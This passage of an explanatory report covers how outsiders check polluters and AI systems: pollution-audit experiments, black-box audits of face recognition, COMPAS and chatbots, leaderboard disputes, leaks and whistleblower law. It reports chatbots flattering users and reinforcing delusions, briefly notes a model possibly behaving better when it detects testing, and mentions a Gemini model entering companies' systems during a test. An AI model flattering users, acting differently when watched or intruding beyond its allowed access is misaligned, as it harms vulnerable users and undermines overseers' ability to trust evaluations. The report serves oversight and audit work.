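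Buntaine and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement in China is largely due to a lack of public pressure and unlikely to be due to a lack of capacity. The central government had already built the monitoring network, and each bureau typically had a staff member to handle complaints. In Amengual's terms, the agencies had administrative resources, and the volunteers could influence them without a linkage. A bureau with no instruments or inspectors could not have responded as these did.

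### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private firm visits three times a year and reports its readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

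Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the work.
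- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at plants in both systems. In the old system, about 44 of every 100 repeat readings were over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 16. In the new system, about 38 were over the limit and the auditors had reported about 33. The gap was roughly 80% smaller in the new system.

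The old auditors were outsiders who belonged to neither the plant nor the state, but they had a financial reason to please the plant. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. J-PAL, a research network to which the study's economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 estimate also depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo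 and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. One explanation is that accurate audits changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected the board to act on them. When its inspectors found a reading of up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit.

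The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but the cost figure omits some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

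3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the board approved similar changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a plant.

### Air pollution between official measurements

Official air monitoring in the United States has gaps in timing and coverage. Many monitors take a reading only once every three or six days, according to *Citizen Monitoring and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Nguyen, 2025). About 120 million Americans live in counties where the EPA has no monitor for fine particles.

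Polluters who know the monitoring schedule can pollute less on monitored days. Eric Zou tested for this in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), using satellite data on areas where official monitors ran every sixth day. The air was dirtier when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments helped keep the official readings low. Satellites measure haze over an area, so the study could not identify the companies responsible.

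Suppose an agency monitors the air one day in six, and the air contains 10 units of a pollutant on that day and 11 on each of the other five. The official average is 10, while the true average is (10 + 5 × 11)/6, or about 10.8. If the agency doubled the number of monitors but ran them all on the same day, it would still record 10. It would need unannounced or continuous measurement to detect the difference.

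Private sensors can measure pollution continuously. PurpleAir, an American company, sells $140 to $300 sensors that measure fine particles and normally upload their readings to a public map. Between 2016 and 2024, people installed about 21,000 of them across the contiguous United States, where the EPA's network has about 1,000 monitors for the same pollutant.

Nguyen used data from 2013 to 2023 to compare industrial facilities that gained a sensor within five miles with facilities that had none within ten miles. Over the three years after a sensor appeared, "fugitive" emissions, meaning leaks and vapours that usually stay near the ground, fell by about 6.4% relative to the comparison group. For sensors within one mile, the fall was about 8.2%. Emissions from tall chimneys, which mostly pass above sensors mounted on houses, did not change consistently.

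State agencies also inspected facilities near a sensor about 6% more often, and the EPA about 40% more often, though from an average of only 0.31 inspections per facility each year. Nguyen interprets this as regulators using the readings to choose where to inspect, but the study did not observe how they made those decisions.

These results warrant caution. The paper is an unpublished draft, and companies estimate and report their own emissions, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting. The sensors measure particles, while many of the toxic chemicals that companies report are gases. People may also buy sensors where residents are already pressing for action. To address this, Nguyen looked at sensors that people installed because of wildfire smoke and found a larger reduction, of 19%. However, a smoky year might also prompt regulators or companies to act regardless of the sensors.

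A more serious problem is that the main estimated effect changed sign and was no longer statistically significant when Nguyen allowed for changes specific to each county in each year. Nguyen argues that this check removes too much useful variation, because many counties have only one facility. That may be right, but this evidence is still much weaker than that from the two experiments.

### Whether outside enforcement replaces public enforcement

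Several American environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters. Under the Clean Water Act, a group must give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice, and it cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation in court. Any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury. Factories must file reports on what they discharge, so a group can often prove a violation from the company's own figures.

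Under the statute, these citizen suits could either add to public enforcement or replace some of it. The notice period may prompt an agency to bring a case it would otherwise have ignored. But an agency with a tight budget might leave cases to private groups and do less itself.

The sensor study gives some indirect evidence on this question. Combined state and EPA inspections near sensors rose by about 0.20 per facility each year, while state agencies carried out about 0.35 fewer stack tests per facility, a drop of about 13%. Stack tests measure emissions from a chimney. If both estimates are right, regulators made slightly fewer checks in total but chose more of them in response to current information. This would be a poor exchange if they gave up tests that could detect pollution the sensors miss.

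The Chinese experiment found little sign that attention to some plants drew attention away from others, but it lasted only eight months. Over a longer period, a government that planned its budget around volunteers could cut its own staff. Private efforts may also depend on public ones. Nguyen cites research showing that American facilities were most likely to report their own violations to the EPA shortly after an inspection or citation.

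### Conditions that the cases share

In the clearest successes, outsiders could measure pollution without the polluter's consent, compare the readings with a legal limit and take the results to an agency that could act. The American sensors only partly met these conditions.

| Case | What outsiders measured | Legal limit | How they got the readings | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
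| Volkswagen | Nitrogen oxides | Federal limit for the car | Drove the cars | Refuse to approve new models |
| China | Pollutants in air and water emissions | Published limit for each plant | Used official public data | Inspect, fine or temporarily close the plant |
| Gujarat | Pollutants in air and water emissions | Limit for each pollutant | Entered plants under a court-ordered scheme | Close the plant or cut off its electricity |
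| American sensors | Fine particles nearby | Weak regulation of leaks | Installed sensors near the facility | Inspect, though some states restrict use of the data |

Researchers tend to study programmes that seem promising, so a few successes cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary. But some of the failures and partial failures in these cases show why each condition matters.

A measurement is most useful when officials can trace it to a source. People outside the Chinese experiment filed 271,859 pollution complaints while it ran, but only 5,478 concerned violations by plants in the monitoring system. Most complaints described a smell or dirty water without naming a polluter, and local rules allowed bureaus to set aside complaints they could not connect to a source.

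Better instruments do not always solve this problem. Nafus (2023), in *When more is less*, describes communities in an American industrial corridor that successfully campaigned for high-grade air monitors and then tried to link the readings to data from their own health devices. Readings from two monitors about two miles apart differed so much that the residents could not find a consistent connection. Nafus points out that regulations are usually based on a single cause having a single effect, which such detailed data may not show.

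When there is a legal limit, a reading above it may be a violation, and an agency can judge how serious the violation is. The Gujarat board, for example, kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Leaks from American facilities are harder to judge against a limit because regulators give them less attention than chimney emissions.

Gujarat only partly met the condition about consent, because auditors had to enter the plants. The law required plants to accept an audit, but about 30% submitted no report in a typical year. Some claimed the requirement did not apply to them, and others had closed or chose to risk a penalty. The plants also knew when auditors would come, so they could run their pollution controls just for the visit. An outsider who can take samples from a public road or a neighbour's garden avoids both problems.

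Finally, an agency must be legally allowed to use the data outsiders give it. Nguyen reports that West Virginia, Louisiana and Kentucky have passed laws limiting the use of community-collected air data. In effect, these laws keep PurpleAir readings out of court cases and enforcement actions. Regulators in those states can see the readings on the public map, but they need other evidence to penalise a polluter.

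## Testing a released AI system without the developer's help

An outsider can test a released AI system by using it as a customer would, which researchers call a black-box audit. A researcher can question a public chatbot, and an auditor can usually buy access to image recognition that a company sells to software developers. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating worked in much the same way, by driving its cars on the road with measuring instruments.

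Interpreting the results is harder than it was for the cars. A chatbot's flattery has no unit of measurement or legal limit, as nitrogen oxides do, and the chatbot may behave differently next month or with another user.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with a specific claim to check or harm to look for, such as whether a chatbot praises a user who describes a delusion. "Is this chatbot safe?" is too broad to test.

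The auditor then prepares inputs, such as photographs, exam questions or a script for an invented user. If the product might treat people differently, the auditor also needs test accounts that differ only in the trait under study.

Outside testers can send inputs through the website or app that ordinary people use, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send queries automatically. They don't always have automated access to a finished product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses building and testing a copy of the chatbot instead. This is faster and probably cheaper, but the results may not hold for the real product.

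A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor needs more than one answer. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put every question to each system five times. The auditor scores the answers with an answer key, human graders or another AI model, and people should check a sample of any automated grades.

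An error rate of 10% means little on its own, so the auditor compares it with a baseline, such as the rate for another group of people, a rival product or an earlier version. The auditor also records the model's name and version, the date, the settings and the exact inputs, so that others can repeat the test.

Many auditors warn the developer before publishing their findings. Software security researchers have long done this through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it. At a 2024 workshop covered by the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that AI flaws are more complex than ordinary software flaws because they can lie in the model or in any of the software around it.

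### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified some people's gender more accurately than others'. Existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable because most of the people in them had lighter skin (80% in one leading collection and 86% in another). So they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale.

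Overall, Microsoft's service was wrong about 6.3% of the faces, Face++'s about 10.0% and IBM's about 12.1%. But for darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, while for lighter-skinned men all three were below 1%.

Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have caused the higher error rates for darker-skinned women. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, where the photographs were similar in quality to the European ones and skin types varied most. All three services still did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors on the South African photographs.

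The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 and published the results, naming the companies, the following February. All three companies released new versions. In August 2018 a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups that each service classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
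|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies clearly improved on this test. Comparing them with Amazon and Kairos gives weaker evidence that naming caused the improvement, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

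IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, but the auditors' follow-up study measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

Companies may also fix only what auditors test. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's services had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. A regulator that relied on one well-known audit could therefore wrongly conclude that a company had fixed the problem across all tasks.

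### COMPAS and the choice of measure

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica audited it without querying it, by comparing the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016).

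COMPAS's predictions were correct for 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants, but its mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because it classified black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that the tool did not look unbiased to the defendants it had wrongly marked as future criminals.

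Both descriptions of the data can be true. For any group of defendants, let

- *p* be the share who reoffend;
- *V* be the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend;
- *S* be the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk;
- *F* be the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

The tool correctly labels a fraction *pS* of the group as high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − *V*)/*V* wrong ones, and all the wrong ones fall on the 1 − *p* who don't reoffend. Therefore

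*F* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*)/*V*] × *S*.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend (*V*), and the tool labels 60% of reoffenders high-risk (*S*). If half of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk (*F*) is 40% in the first group and about 17% in the second. A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group. When groups reoffend at different rates, no useful tool can equalise *V*, *S* and *F* unless its high-risk labels are always right.

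Which rates ought to be equal depends on how much weight society gives to each kind of mistake, and more data cannot settle that. Unlike a pollution reading above a legal limit, unequal false alarm rates are evidence of a violation only if a rule requires them to be equal.

Other researchers could reanalyse the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that an error in building the dataset had raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected *V*, but had little effect on the false alarm rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

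### Testing chatbots as people use them

In the summer of 2025, news reports described people whose long conversations with chatbots had encouraged delusions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, examined how ChatGPT responds in such conversations. They used another language model to play a user who believed in a conspiracy, showed signs of psychosis or mania, or explored pseudoscience. For 20 turns, research assistants copied the model's messages into ChatGPT's website by hand and copied ChatGPT's replies back.

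The researchers held 56 conversations, using 14 opening messages with each of two models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the website and the API. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help.

On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn.

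Testing only through the API would have been misleading. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website than through the API, though the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the models on the website.

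Fourteen conversations per version is a small sample, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on overall harmful and helpful behaviour, but the main results were the same with either grader.

Wang and colleagues found a more general difference between APIs and websites when they put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. The questions came from nine standard tests of ability, bias and flattery. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the average gap for each system ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% through the API and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3%, but Haiku scored slightly higher than Sonnet on the website.

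The researchers tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, and by changing the API's settings. Neither method worked reliably. The researchers could not confirm that a website and its API ran exactly the same model, so the cause of the difference remains unknown.

A company could reasonably tell a regulator that an audit done only through the API did not test its consumer product. By the same argument, good API results do not show that the product is safe. But testing through a website takes much longer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used API access to simulate 810 conversations about mental health across nine models, more than 14 times as many as Kirgis and colleagues ran partly by hand.

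### Personalisation, silent updates and account bans

A chatbot may adapt its answers to a user's earlier conversations, which makes it hard to know whether a result applies to other users. Wang and colleagues created new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and opened a fresh browser for each trial. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats.

These precautions make results easier to compare, but the results show only how the product responds to a new user. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory of past conversations makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but their method could not test this. To study personalisation, auditors can give test accounts different histories or ask real users for theirs.

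Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with results the SpiralBench project had collected in August from the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

Auditors can reduce this problem by testing a version with a fixed date, when the API offers one, and by repeating the audit. Wang and colleagues also sent each question to all the systems within seconds, so that an update during the study would be less likely to distort the comparison. But outsiders cannot rerun a test on a version that the company has withdrawn, so dated transcripts may then be the only evidence an official can use.

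Outside testers risk having their accounts banned, because companies look for automated activity and their terms of service may forbid it. Bans can end a study early, or bias its results if accounts that ask about dangerous subjects are more likely to lose access.

To avoid overloading the websites or triggering bot detection, Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a limit. They also spread the trials over three to five accounts per company. Researchers can also copy messages by hand, but this is slow. A company can still exclude researchers who use these methods, so many researchers want safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing that follows stated rules. These methods also don't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

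### Checking how others rank models

Many people judge AI models by public rankings, which can also mislead. On Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data covering 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models, and submitted some models of their own. They found that certain developers had tested many versions privately and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which developers can use to improve their models' scores.

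Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good models, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed how much this advantage matters. It said the advantage was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of the Arena.

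New votes correct for luck if they go to the same version, but they don't help a buyer if the ranked version differs from the one on sale. Singh and colleagues reported that nothing guaranteed the two would match.

Some of the critics worked for Cohere, a company whose models were on the ranking, so they had a stake in the dispute. Working there also gave them a reason to investigate, because they had noticed that their own model appeared in fewer contests than they expected.

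LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional until more votes came in. According to its September 2025 policy, LMArena now records changes to its method in a public log.

### How many trials a rare failure requires

Rare failures are difficult to find by querying a system from outside. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an auditor needs

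*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, *n* is about 30,000. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily. At Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 queries every three hours, 30,000 trials would take 25 days, and the company might update the model in that time. A sample of 1,120 answers, the number Kirgis and colleagues collected, would have only about an 11% chance of including such a failure.

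A monitor who sees one failure also learns little about how often it happens. If a system fails once in 30,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

Grading is also difficult. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 30,000 trials, in which only three real failures are expected. People would have to check every flagged answer, as the graduate students in the Chinese pollution experiment had to check thousands of apparent violations.

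An auditor who knows which subject to test needs far fewer trials. Suppose a system fails in one answer out of 100 when a user mentions a particular medicine. About 300 trials on that subject would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The auditor still could not tell how common the failure is in ordinary use, because they would not know how often people mention the medicine.

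### Donated conversations and incident databases

Users encounter the thousand daily failures in this example even when no auditor is testing, so their records can reveal problems that a planned test would miss. Researchers can collect these records through data donation, in which people give them copies of their own chatbot conversations. European data protection law helps by giving people a right to obtain the personal data that a company holds about them.

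For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people obtained their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and uploaded them to the researchers' website, after reading about the risks and giving consent. They then answered a survey about themselves and how they used chatbots. The 300 donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a much larger public collection. Donated histories may therefore include more of the long conversations in which problems can develop gradually.

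People who donate their chatbot conversations may not be typical users, and they can hold back embarrassing or distressing ones. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) drew on 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, two chatbot companion services. After the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real life, 145 were left. The transcripts also omitted the settings users had chosen for their companions, so it was hard to tell how much the company's design had shaped a reply.

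To offset these weaknesses, the researchers added 386 transcripts from a controlled study in which 110 people talked weekly to a chatbot for four weeks. The donated transcripts showed what happened on commercial services that outsiders could not otherwise observe. In the controlled study, the researchers knew how the chatbot was set up.

Public incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI products. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group the reports, many of them news stories, by event. A regulator can use such a database to see whether an apparently isolated complaint resembles earlier ones.

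These databases cannot show how often a product fails, because they don't record how many times people used it without trouble. The number of entries for a chatbot might double because it has twice as many users. Coverage also depends on someone recognising and reporting the harm, so a discriminatory decision that the victim never learns about will probably be missing.

An auditor can use a single report to decide which test to run. If a user reports that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer about a medicine, an auditor can ask it several hundred similar questions and measure how often its answers are dangerous. An error rate on a defined set of questions is harder for the company to dismiss than one person's screenshot.

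## Journalists, watchdog groups and company insiders

A tester can measure how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but cannot tell from the answers whether the company knew about the problem or had decided to accept it. Officials often need to know, because the law may treat a company more severely for ignoring a fault than for missing one. Journalists and watchdog groups search documents and insiders' accounts for evidence of what the company knew and decided.

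Company employees may hand over internal documents or explain how managers reached a decision. Users and their families can describe what happened to them and share their messages. Emails that a company hands over in a lawsuit may appear in court filings. All of this material needs checking because a leaked document may be an abandoned draft, a former employee may have a grievance, and lawyers quote the emails that help their clients.

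A reporter who obtains a document first has to confirm that it is genuine, for example by showing it to someone else who worked on it. The reporter then puts the main claims to the company, which can correct mistakes or give its own account before publication.

A journalist's request for comment sometimes changes what a company does. When users reported AI-generated Facebook videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately, Meta replied that the videos did not break its rules. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, reports that the company changed its position after her publication, Futurism, followed up. Meta already knew about the videos from the users' reports, so the prospect of publicity probably caused the change.

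### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff which chatbot answers the company considered acceptable. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and praise a child's body, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that black people were less intelligent than white people if a user asked for one.

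Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine. According to *IA da Meta permitia conversas 'sensuais' com crianças e diálogos racistas*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, Meta's legal and engineering departments and its head of ethics had all approved it. A tester might have obtained the same answers from the chatbot, but Meta could then have blamed a malfunction. The approvals showed that the company had accepted such answers as policy.

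In a Reuters story published in August 2025, Meta said that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company prohibited content that sexualised children. Meta did not provide the revised guidelines, so nobody outside the company could check the correction. Superinteressante noted that Meta had not responded on other disputed passages, such as those on race.

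A second leak confirmed the change. Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) describes guidelines from September 2025 that prohibited sexual content in conversations with teenagers, a change the magazine attributes to public scrutiny. Under the new guidelines, chatbots were also to direct teenagers with eating disorders to a hotline, but they could not advise teenagers about contraception, puberty or where to get an abortion. The documents do not show that the earlier criticism caused these further restrictions, but a company under pressure to protect children may find it easier to ban a whole subject than to separate harmful answers from useful ones.

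A court filing later revealed some of the arguments inside the company. New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained employees' emails and messages through the lawsuit. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, writing that he did not think this was "advisable or defensible". In March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the managers in charge of the chatbots had refused and attributed the decision to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

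Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. Stone said the documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so it is only second-hand evidence of his views. It is much better evidence that safety staff had raised objections more than a year before Reuters published the guidelines.

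Reporting can also expose events that outsiders had no opportunity to examine. In September 2026, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. A company that finds traces of an intrusion may be unable to tell that an AI model was responsible, let alone that the model's developer was testing it at the time. Google's confirmation meant readers no longer had to rely on the newspaper's sources.

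### Watchdog groups and broken promises

Watchdog groups can do useful work without a leak, because AI companies make many of their promises in public. In May 2024, for example, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports that they agreed to assess their models' risks, set limits on what they would tolerate and be open with the public about the process.

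The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, tracked which of these companies had published the safety policies they had promised. It also watches for unannounced changes to companies' policies. In June 2025 the Midas Project and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and former employees' statements about how OpenAI's leaders ran the company. Much of the material was already public but scattered across news reports, court papers and corporate records.

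These projects are cheap to run and easy for others to check. They can show that a company missed a deadline or weakened the wording of a promise, but not whether its staff follow a published policy.

Other groups collect evidence from the people a company's decisions affect. Repro Uncensored, an advocacy group, gathers data on posts that Meta removes. Mother Jones reports that removals of content about reproductive health, LGBTQ communities and groups led by sex workers more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Repro Uncensored campaigns on the issue, so a regulator would need to know how it collected the numbers.

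### Why employees are important sources

Employees can see unreleased models and failed tests that outsiders cannot. In an open letter of June 4, 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued that companies had only weak duties to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be causing the problem. The employees also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

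They asked the companies to:

- stop using agreements that ban criticism of risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support open criticism by current and former staff;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other routes fail.

The employees accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first once it existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. It also said it needed to keep its technology away from people who might misuse it.

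OpenAI had dropped one such restriction weeks before the letter. Vox had reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, an Egyptian newspaper report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's shares and would not, and it released most of them from the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. At least one former employee said they had lost shares worth several times their family's other wealth by refusing to sign.

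Employees can also reveal what a company chooses not to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what was published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. WIRED later reported, according to Windows Central, that at least two more researchers had left because the company was cautious about publishing unfavourable findings. These accounts come from people who disagreed with their employer, but the same complaint from several people over several years is harder to dismiss than one.

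### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses the employees' complaint about risks that no law covers. It protects staff who report a danger when they have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects those who report violations of SB 53 itself. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

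These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, such as a manager with authority over them. This part of the law does not cover an engineer who works on another product and discovers a danger by chance, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

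The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within the deadline, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But it covers breaches of EU law, so someone who reports a danger that no rule addresses may have no protection.

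The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry. As introduced, it covers reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor about lawbreaking or serious dangers, but not disclosures to the press. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights.

None of these measures clearly protects an employee who shares a concern with an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither an authority nor part of the company. A dispute at OpenAI soon showed why employees might need that protection.

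### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which METR carried out with staff from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Balesni had also worked on the breach, and Wang had helped lead calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

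*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's latest model more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, the company dismissed all three.

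Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, of passing on the information. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. Korbak says he used Signal and OpenAI's internal messaging system to talk to Greenblatt about the breach. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

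OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

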